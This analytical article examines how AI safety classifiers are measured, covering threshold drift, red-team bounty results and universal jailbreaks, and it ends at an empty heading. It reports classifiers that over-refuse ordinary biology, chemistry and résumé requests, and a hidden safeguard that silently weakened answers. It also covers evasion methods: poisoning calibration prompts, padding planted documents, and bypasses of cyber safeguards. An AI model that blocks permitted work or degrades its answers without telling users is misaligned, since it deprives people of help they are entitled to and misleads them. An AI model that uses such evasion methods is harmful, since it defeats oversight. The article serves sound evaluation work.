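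Rules about suspicious phrases can reduce detection, though. A simple classifier that only counted words and word pairs detected 23.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when the benign prompts came from NotInject, which is full of words such as "ignore". After the researchers added signals for typical attack phrases, detection fell to 1.1%.

### Thresholds that exceed their budget

The PromptShield team and the researchers who produced the last table both set their low-false-positive thresholds on the same test data they used to measure detection. The PromptShield team acknowledges that it should have used separate data. Both sets of figures show how much a detector could catch with a threshold that exactly fits the traffic. A deployer has to choose a threshold before seeing future traffic, so they can't count on catching as much.

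Tehabsim and colleagues measured how setting a threshold on one dataset affects the false positive rate on another. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then counted false positives on real users' messages from ToxicChat. They also set thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat messages. The table gives the results on Llama-2 for the four internal detectors and for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

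| | False positives, Dolly threshold | Attacks flagged | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK appears to catch 96.5% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but on real messages it flags almost five times as many harmless ones as intended. With a threshold that fits real traffic, it catches 57.0% of attacks. Across the four chat models, MTK's false positive rate on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

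Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with a sample of only 200 prompts, chance alone could plausibly produce a false positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of their results were higher. Samples of 200 ToxicChat messages also gave MTK better thresholds than 200 Dolly prompts did, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. The error for MTK and the linear probe also arose because their stored examples of harmless text included other Dolly prompts, which made new Dolly prompts score as unusually harmless.

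Thresholds from ToxicChat worked better than thresholds from Dolly on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, though not perfectly. PromptShield reports a milder version of the problem. Thresholds set for false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% on application requests gave rates of 1.61% and 0.18% on chat messages, although the detector had trained on both kinds of data. A version trained without chat messages gave 2.15% and 0.38%.

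### When the underlying model changes

A probe reads the internal activations of the main model, so an update to that model can shift the probe's scores even if the probe stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the main model without changing the probes. They report 18 main comparisons, covering 16 updates of public models.

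In 10 of the 18 cases, the false positive rate at least doubled. In one it fell by more than half, and in the other seven it stayed between half and double its original value. The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC only moved from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a team that tracked only detected attacks would have thought the update was an improvement.

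Another Mistral update had the opposite effect. When version 0.2 of the instruction-following model replaced version 0.1, the probe's false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, and its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users would have noticed fewer refusals, but the deployer would have had no warning that the probe was missing far more attacks. AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

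AUROC does not reflect these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, attacks still rank above benign prompts as often as before, but more of both exceed the old threshold.

The count of 10 in 18 probably overstates the danger of a routine update. Eight of the ten were among the nine comparisons in which the old model was a base model, and most of those updates made the large change of turning it into an instruction-following model. In the other nine, the old model was already trained to follow instructions, and the rate at least doubled in two. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

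To correct this, a deployer can keep the benign prompts used to set the original threshold, run them through the updated model and use the results to set a new threshold. This needs no new labels. In the nine comparisons that started from base models, it brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Setting the threshold from stored prompts requires keeping those prompts safe from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% limit on false positives, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can therefore raise the threshold to the level of the worst attacks. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

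### Missing and miscalculated rates

Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 evaluations in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* and counted 12 that report no false positive rate at the deployed threshold. The evaluations tested defences for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted false ones. Their table marks ten of the 21 as "no" and three as partial, nominal or not applicable, so the 12 include a couple of borderline cases. These defences filter documents rather than chat requests, so the share may be different for chat classifiers.

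Kumar and Sahaym also rebuilt several of the defences and compared the target false positive rates with the rates they measured. One defence with a 1% target blocked 10.3% of clean documents, while another with the same target blocked 0.3%. A third had a 10% target and blocked 9.8%. Others had no target, including one that blocked 42.0% of clean documents.

A threshold can also stop working because the attacks change. Kumar and Sahaym trained a document classifier that caught every planted medical document. When they padded the planted documents with shuffled filler words to match the length of clean ones, the classifier missed 98.6% of them at its existing threshold. With a new threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it missed 32.1%, so it could still tell many planted documents from clean ones. Someone who saw only its AUROC on the padded documents, 0.953, would not know that the deployed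 defence had almost stopped working.

A published false positive rate can be wrong. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) rechecked DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop AI agents from passing malicious instructions to one another. DonkeyRail flags a reply that copies too much text from the records the agent has read. Its developers had published results for 21 configurations, but they had estimated all the rates from the ROC curve instead of applying the threshold and counting. Direct counting changed the false positive rate in 19 configurations, and it changed either that rate or the detection rate in all 21.

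Such an error can be large. Suppose 99% of benign requests score 0.1 and the other 1% score 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 then flags 1% of them. The curve has points only at the two scores that occur, with a false positive rate of 100% at a threshold of 0.1 and 1% at 0.9. A straight line between these points gives a false positive rate of about 50% at 0.5.

### How many benign requests a test needs

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

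(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The rule gives the following limits for a test with no false alarms.

| Benign requests in the test | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (the safe prompts in XSTest) | 1.2% |
| 339 (NotInject) | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect result on XSTest therefore can't show that a classifier meets even a 1% false positive budget. The smallest test set behind the results at 1%, 5% and 10% has only 40 benign prompts. One false alarm in that set is a rate of 2.5%, so a classifier stays within 1% only if it has none. DeBERTa's figure of 74.4% at 1% comes from this set.

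A test of 3,000 requests can show a false positive rate below 0.1% only if none of them triggers a false alarm. With one false alarm, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 / n, where n is the number of requests, so the test needs roughly 4,700 requests. A classifier with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would get through 3,000 requests without a false alarm only 22% of the time. With 20,000 requests, it could raise up to 12 false alarms and still pass, and it would pass about 79% of the time.

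Choosing a threshold also takes a large sample. If the target false positive rate is 0.1% and the sample has 1,000 benign requests, a single request determines the threshold. With 10,000, the ten highest scores determine it, and the true false positive rate will typically differ from the target by no more than about a third of the target. PromptShield's results at 0.05% are even less certain. If half of its 24,000 test examples were benign, those results would rest on about six false alarms per detector. The team also found that results at extremely low rates varied with how it split its training data.

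These calculations account for chance but not for differences between test data and real traffic. Xiao used 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models to set a stricter threshold for DonkeyRail, at which the classifier flagged none of them. By the rule above, the false positive rate should have been below 1.6%. But on 192 replies per model to newly worded requests, the classifier flagged 15 (7.8%) for one model and 69 (35.9%) for the other. The replies were also not independent, because each set came from only 24 request templates, and eight near-copies of one request provide much less evidence than eight different requests.

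### What strict budgets leave undetected

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best detector in the PromptShield test missed more than a third of attacks, and the existing detectors missed over 90%. One could object that a safeguard that misses so many attacks isn't worth having, and that evaluations should allow more false alarms.

A detector catches more attacks if it is allowed more false alarms, but each additional attack caught adds more false alarms than the last. The table applies the larger PromptShield detector's results to a million requests, 1,000 of which are attacks.

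| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Benign requests blocked | Extra false blocks per extra attack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 475 | 500 | – |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 18 |
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 71 |

Raising the allowed false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1% adds only about three false blocks for each additional attack caught, while raising it from 0.5% to 1% adds 71.

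Allowing more false positives does little to improve a weak detector's results. If Prompt Guard's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, it flags 34 more attacks on this traffic and blocks 8,991 more benign requests, or about 265 for each additional attack. Its low detection rate at strict limits is mainly due to the detector rather than the limit on false positives.

The objection is stronger for the first stage of a cascade, which doesn't need a strict limit on false positives. Testing only at a 0.1% false positive rate could lead a developer to choose the wrong detector for that stage. Of two PromptShield detectors built on FLAN-T5, the smaller detects 62.9% of attacks at a 0.5% false positive rate, compared with 46.3% for the larger, but at 0.1% the larger detects 40.6% and the smaller 34.7%. Reporting detection at several false positive rates avoids this problem and takes almost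 no extra work, since the same scores can be used for each.

Training or adjusting a detector for the attacks it misses can help, but sometimes it lowers detection of other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples stored in MTK with prompts resembling SAA, then reset the threshold to meet the same 5% limit on false positives. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and cut the average for the other kinds from 47.2% to 9.5%.

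Adding a different kind of detector may work better. At a 1% false positive rate, perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four chat models, and the four internal detectors caught almost none. Perplexity did poorly on jailbreaks written in fluent language, so it could supplement the other detectors but not replace them. However, two detectors that each flag 1% of benign requests may together flag up to 2%. To stay within 1%, a deployer would have to split that 1% between them and measure how many attacks the pair catches at the stricter thresholds.

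## What red teams find when the refusal rate is held down

The tests described so far run each attack once and count how many pass. Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If a classifier detects 95% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 attempts, that is 64%. The formula is the same one used for a user's chance of a false block during a session, with the miss rate in place of the false positive rate.

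A deployer can lower the threshold to make the attacker work harder, but false alarms soon become intolerable. The last column below gives the false positive rate that the better of the two example classifiers from the first section would have at each detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance that one of 20 attempts passes | Attempts for an even chance of success | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
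| 95% | 64% | 14 | 3% |
| 99% | 18% | 69 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 693 | 34% |

When this classifier is set to detect 99.9% of attacks, it blocks a third of legitimate requests, and an attacker who makes about 700 attempts still has an even chance of getting at least one through.

### Why attempts are not independent

One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so repetition helps less than the formula suggests. Suppose the 5% of attacks that pass are all of one kind, which always passes, and the other 95% never pass. An attacker who knows only one kind of attack then has a 5% chance of success, however often they try. Success also depends on which question the attacker wants answered. When Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their first classifiers, only four of the attackers' reports contained a usable answer to the hardest of ten test questions, while more than 30 contained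 one to the easiest.

Attackers learn something from each refusal about what the classifier reacts to, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once an attack works, it usually keeps working until the developer notices, and other people can copy it.

Anthropic notes in its account of a public trial that it could normally update its classifiers when it finds a weakness and watch for users who repeatedly trigger them. It did not change the classifiers during the trial. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

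Red teams working on weapons-related safeguards therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues explain the focus with a simple model of a scientific process that requires N steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded AI model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers, they assume a 60% chance of an equally good answer and a 40% chance of one with half the detail, which lets the step succeed half the time. Each step then succeeds with probability

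0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, with them. That is a reduction of roughly 36,000 times. (The paper gives a median of 100,000.)

Almost all of this reduction comes from treating the steps as independent. If one jailbreak gets full answers to every question, the attacker's chance returns to 7.7%. Sharma and colleagues list independence as one of the model's simplifications and call the model illustrative.

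### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. An estimated 183 people actively participated, spending about 4,700 hours in total (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400).

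None of the red teams' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half that detail. No report answered more than five with the full detail of an unguarded model.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this rate was impractically high, so the prototype's resistance to attack is evidence about a classifier that nobody could deploy as a general product.

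They then built a version that could run in a real product. It used a smaller model and a longer list of permitted topics, and covered only chemical weapons. They chose its thresholds to catch as many test attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on the borderline prompts in OR-Bench. On single WildChat messages, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.

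The figures people usually quote come from this version. The classifiers cut the success rate of the test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so the system blocked over 95% of them. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. It was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

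Nobody in the bounty programme attacked this version. The 4.4% is a miss rate on a fixed set of attacks that the researchers generated in advance. A third version, which used the improved methods but covered the prototype's full range of weapons, has the same limitation. It refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic and let through even fewer of the bounty programme's old attacks than the prototype had. It appears to improve greatly on both errors, though Sharma and colleagues warn that the red teamers had not targeted it. People who had spent two months on it might have found other attacks.

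The public trial in February 2025 came closer to a proper test. It used eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the version in the trial, so the result can't be compared with either the 44% or the 0.38% figure.

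### Four systems with strict refusal limits

Cunningham and colleagues attacked systems whose refusal rates were already low. They compared four:

- their own version of the older design, with one classifier on the request and another on the answer
- an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request
- a two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers
- a production system, in which a probe screens the traffic and a separate classifier helps to judge what the probe escalates.

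The first two systems had their thresholds set so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. In the cascade, the second stage had to meet that limit on its own. The offline tests that led to the production system also used the 0.1% limit.

Red teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models used an unguarded model's answers to write a marking scheme for each question, then graded the answers the attackers obtained. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. An attack that obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions qualified as a high-risk vulnerability.

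Because the campaigns differed in size, the main measure is the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The researchers counted attempts only from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, which excluded participants who seemed to be using their access for something other than red teaming.

| | Computing for the classifiers (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
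|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

These rates are thousands of times lower than the earlier system's 4.4% miss rate, but the two measures are not comparable. A miss is one attack that passes on one question, while a high-risk vulnerability is a method that works on at least six questions and that whoever finds it can use again.

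### Escalating instead of refusing

A cascade's first stage can flag many queries because the second stage decides which to refuse. Out of a million production queries, the probe in the final system escalated about 55,000, or 5.5%, and the system refused about 500. Refusing every query the probe flagged would have meant about 110 times as many refusals.

The cost follows from the share of traffic that reaches the second stage:

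cost per query = cost of the first stage + share escalated × cost of the second stage

In the earlier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per query, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that, as the paper reports. A probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. With a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055 units per query, an eightfold saving that also matches the paper.

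A second check also misses some attacks, so a simple cascade can't detect more than its second stage would alone (see the section on base rates). But the second stage examines only one query in 18, so a deployer can run a better check there than it could on every query.

The final system also keeps the probe's evidence after escalation. It adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and compares the total with a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tested this combination on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers whose data they had not used for training. With both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the combination let fewer attacks through than the separate classifier alone, and could do so at a hundredth of the computing cost. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper of a better classifier rather than a stricter one, although the attacks were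 again a fixed set. (The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges, but equal weights did nearly as well.)

Scoring an answer as the model writes it also gives the probe many chances to flag a legitimate request by mistake. A 500-token answer gives it 500 chances, and a single false alarm is enough to send the exchange to the second stage. The system therefore averages the probe's scores over recent tokens, so that one stray high score doesn't escalate the exchange.

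### What the refusal rates measure

The 0.05% is a flag rate on unlabelled traffic. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. They measured it in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a classifier scores real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, instead describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

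A flag rate is a poor basis for comparing classifiers, because a higher rate could mean more false alarms or more attacks caught. Labeling the flagged queries would show which. A million queries produce about 500 flags, which one person could review in a long working day at a minute each.

In its summary, Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. The drop from that rate is about 32%.

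Part of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073% may arise because Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. If each conversation contained five queries and the refusals were independent, a rate of 0.073% per query would affect 0.36% of conversations. The 0.38% figure is also imprecise. If the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

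The production system also refused more queries than either the exchange classifier or the cascade, about 500 per million compared with 380 and 360. Its measured vulnerability rate is lower, but a deployer with plenty of computing power might still prefer one of the other two because they refuse less. The comparison is rough because the systems ran at different times and in front of different models. According to an appendix to the paper, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but according to the main text, the production system's rate covers a full month.

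### What one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts shows

With only one vulnerability found, the result depends heavily on chance. If the attempts were independent, the true rate per thousand could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 for the production system and from 0.010 to 0.032 for the older design. These ranges overlap, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

A direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. At the older design's measured rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, or 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the older rate. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

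The evidence for the newer designs as a group is somewhat stronger. Red teams found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, the cascade and the production system combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If all the systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time. So it is reasonable to believe that scoring answers together with requests helped, but it is much less clear that the production system is harder to break than the other two.

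All of these calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat attempts as independent, which they are not. One skilled person can find several related vulnerabilities, and another can send thousands of nearly identical prompts that add almost nothing to the search.

The rules also changed between the second and third campaigns. For the cascade and the production system, red teamers no longer used up credits with each attempt, which probably encouraged more low-effort prompts and so lowered the rate per thousand. They also received old questions with their marking schemes, which should have helped them and raised the rate. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more of them. It is not known which of these changes had the largest effect.

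Time to discovery is easy to misread. The production system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as red teams find more vulnerabilities, because each one is another chance of a quick discovery. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the production system's one. The researchers prefer the rate per thousand because the other measures depend more on how much red teaming each system received.

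A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. Nobody who attacked the cascade in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that matched the standard on all eight questions. But a footnote to the paper reports that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Red teaming is also too slow to plot a curve of detection against false positives. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system at one setting. A developer who wants to compare ten thresholds has to replay recorded attacks, then use live attackers to check the chosen threshold.

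### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic designed, ran and graded both studies and has a commercial interest in the results, although the attackers in its bounty programmes were outsiders. The problem is not limited to Anthropic. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models.

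The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards from several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though finding them was taking experts longer for some models and kinds of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. It also reports times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single robustness figure for a product could hide this difference.

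A later outside test did not break the strongest systems. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five risk areas.

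| | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

This is consistent with the institute's finding. FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, and calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Even for attacks assembled in the same way, zero successes in 1,500 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.2%, by the rule of three from the previous section. Skilled people who invent new attacks for one particular system may do better. Anthropic's later biology tests show how much depends on the attacker. An automated red-teaming system found more severe jailbreaks than human testers had in 23 of 24 test combinations, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

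FAR.AI's results also cover whole products, so they combine the classifiers' blocks with the models' own refusals. Its announcement gives no refusal rates on legitimate requests. That omission matters most for Claude Fable 5, because FAR.AI published its results in July 2026, before Anthropic relaxed the launch rules under which the model's classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. Some of the model's robustness may therefore have come from blocking biologists' legitimate questions.

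## What false alarms look like in live use

While red teams look for attacks that a classifier misses, ordinary users run into its false alarms, including on kinds of harmless requests that no test set covered. Once the classifier is in a product, its developer can count flags, read appeals and complaints, and see how often people abandon a task after a flag. These are evidence about false alarms, but they don't give a false positive rate and reveal almost nothing about missed attacks.

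### What live traffic can and cannot reveal

Live requests come without labels. Reviewers can label a sample of the flagged requests fairly easily because there are few of them, but missed attacks are much harder to find. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier misses 5% of attacks, about 1 in 200,000 of the requests that pass is a missed attack. At one minute per request, reviewers would need more than 3,300 hours to find each one.

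According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, Anthropic tested the model by sampling traffic about finding software vulnerabilities from its monitoring probes and having a language model grade it. This produces enough relevant requests to study, but it leaves out any that the probes missed, and the language model's grading mistakes become errors in the labels.

The flag rate also changes when users change. Suppose 400 of 10,000 sessions are about biology and the classifier flags all 400, which is 4% of sessions. If half of the biologists stop using the product, the rate falls to about 2%, although the classifier is as strict as before. Complaint counts also miss people who leave without complaining. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a possible sign of such departures. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that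 routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. His business benefits when customers spread their requests over several models, so he isn't a neutral source.

Complaints come from people who noticed a flag, believed their request was harmless and cared enough to write. A user who gets a weaker answer without being told can't complain, and an attacker whose jailbreak works has no reason to. Complaints can show that a classifier flagged particular requests, but however many there are, they don't give a false positive rate unless someone also counts the harmless requests that passed. Appeals also cover only the flags that somebody contested, but they let a reviewer check and label each request.

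### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

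The rule covered most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic said its conservatively tuned safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 added a fourth area, the development of frontier language models. The safeguard in this area was originally meant to make Fable's answers less effective without telling the user, according to the first version of the card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

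Reports of false alarms began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Security specialists also complained, and one bug report listed in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* is about Fable 5 refusing to help edit an application security architect's résumé.

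IlSoftware.it compared these reports with Anthropic's figure and concluded that things had gone differently in practice. The reports aren't enough to show that, because a few striking cases are compatible with an average below 5%. The figure's timing is a better reason for caution. Anthropic published it on launch day, so it must come from use before the general release, when the mix of users and topics may have been different.

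The hidden safeguard drew the strongest criticism. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling" and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is misaligned. Anthropic relented late on 10 June, and requests for help with training frontier models now also go visibly to Opus. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Outsiders would have struggled to check the claim about false positives, because affected users would have had no flag to report.

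Anthropic later suspended access to both models for a time because, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, Amazon had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Before the launch, a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Users' complaints about excessive blocking could not have revealed this gap in the safeguards either.

On 7 August Anthropic introduced the retrained biology classifier described in the first section, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The improvement was mainly on everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result or understand a symptom. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

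Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity. As with the biology update, part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

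Requests to do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), write exploits or search compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to Opus. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks, and the model's system card states that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

### One classifier, several rates

Anthropic reports figures for sessions, traffic, organisations and interventions per session, and none of these converts directly into another. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and biologists run 400 of those sessions. The classifier flags five requests in each of 300 of the biologists' sessions and one request in each of 100 sessions run by other users.

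| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one flag | 400 / 10,000 | 4% |
| Requests flagged | 1,600 / 200,000 | 0.8% |
| Biologists' sessions with at least one flag | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| Other users' sessions with at least one flag | 100 / 9,600 | 1% |

The developer could truthfully report that the classifier interrupts fewer than 5% of sessions, or flags fewer than 1% of requests, even if the product is unusable for a biologist.

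A small independent test suggests something like this happened with Fable 5. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the model on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
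| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable's classifiers. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the test included, but the differences between subjects are more informative. At 95% confidence, a subject with all 15 questions blocked has a true block rate of at least 82%, while 0 blocks out of 45 questions across mathematics, philosophy and econometrics implies a rate of at most about 6%. The evidence is weaker for the test's first listed finding, that Fable blocks school biology more often than virology, because chance could explain a gap of 15 blocks to 11.

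These results don't contradict Anthropic's claim about sessions. If biology, chemistry and medicine came up in 4% of sessions, Fable could have handed all of them to Opus and still stayed below 5%, as long as little else triggered the classifiers.

The zero for computer security doesn't settle the security specialists' complaints either, because Anthropic weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards long tasks that an agent carries out alone, which are very different from exam questions. Rates can differ just as much between kinds of programming work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, and varied on others.

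A low average rate can include a much higher rate for a few organisations. The published estimate for the hidden safeguard is 0.03% of all traffic. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers. If they were large customers that sent 3% of all traffic, it would have weakened 1%.

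Detection rates also depend on whether they are measured per attempt or per turn. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99%), but only after 27 turns on average. If every turn had the same chance of triggering a flag, that chance would be about 1 in 27, or 4%. The real chance probably varies, because the early turns of an attack may be harmless. Comparing the 99% detection rate per attempt with a false positive rate per turn would therefore be misleading.

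A classifier can intervene much less often and still interrupt just as many users. If 100 users each met ten interventions per session before a change and four after it, interventions per session fell by 60%, but all 100 users are still interrupted. Anthropic has also used the 85% figure for biology in two different ways. In August it covered all biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's testing, and in September it covered benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Fallbacks on those elementary requests could drop sharply without any change for researchers.

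### When defenders sound like attackers

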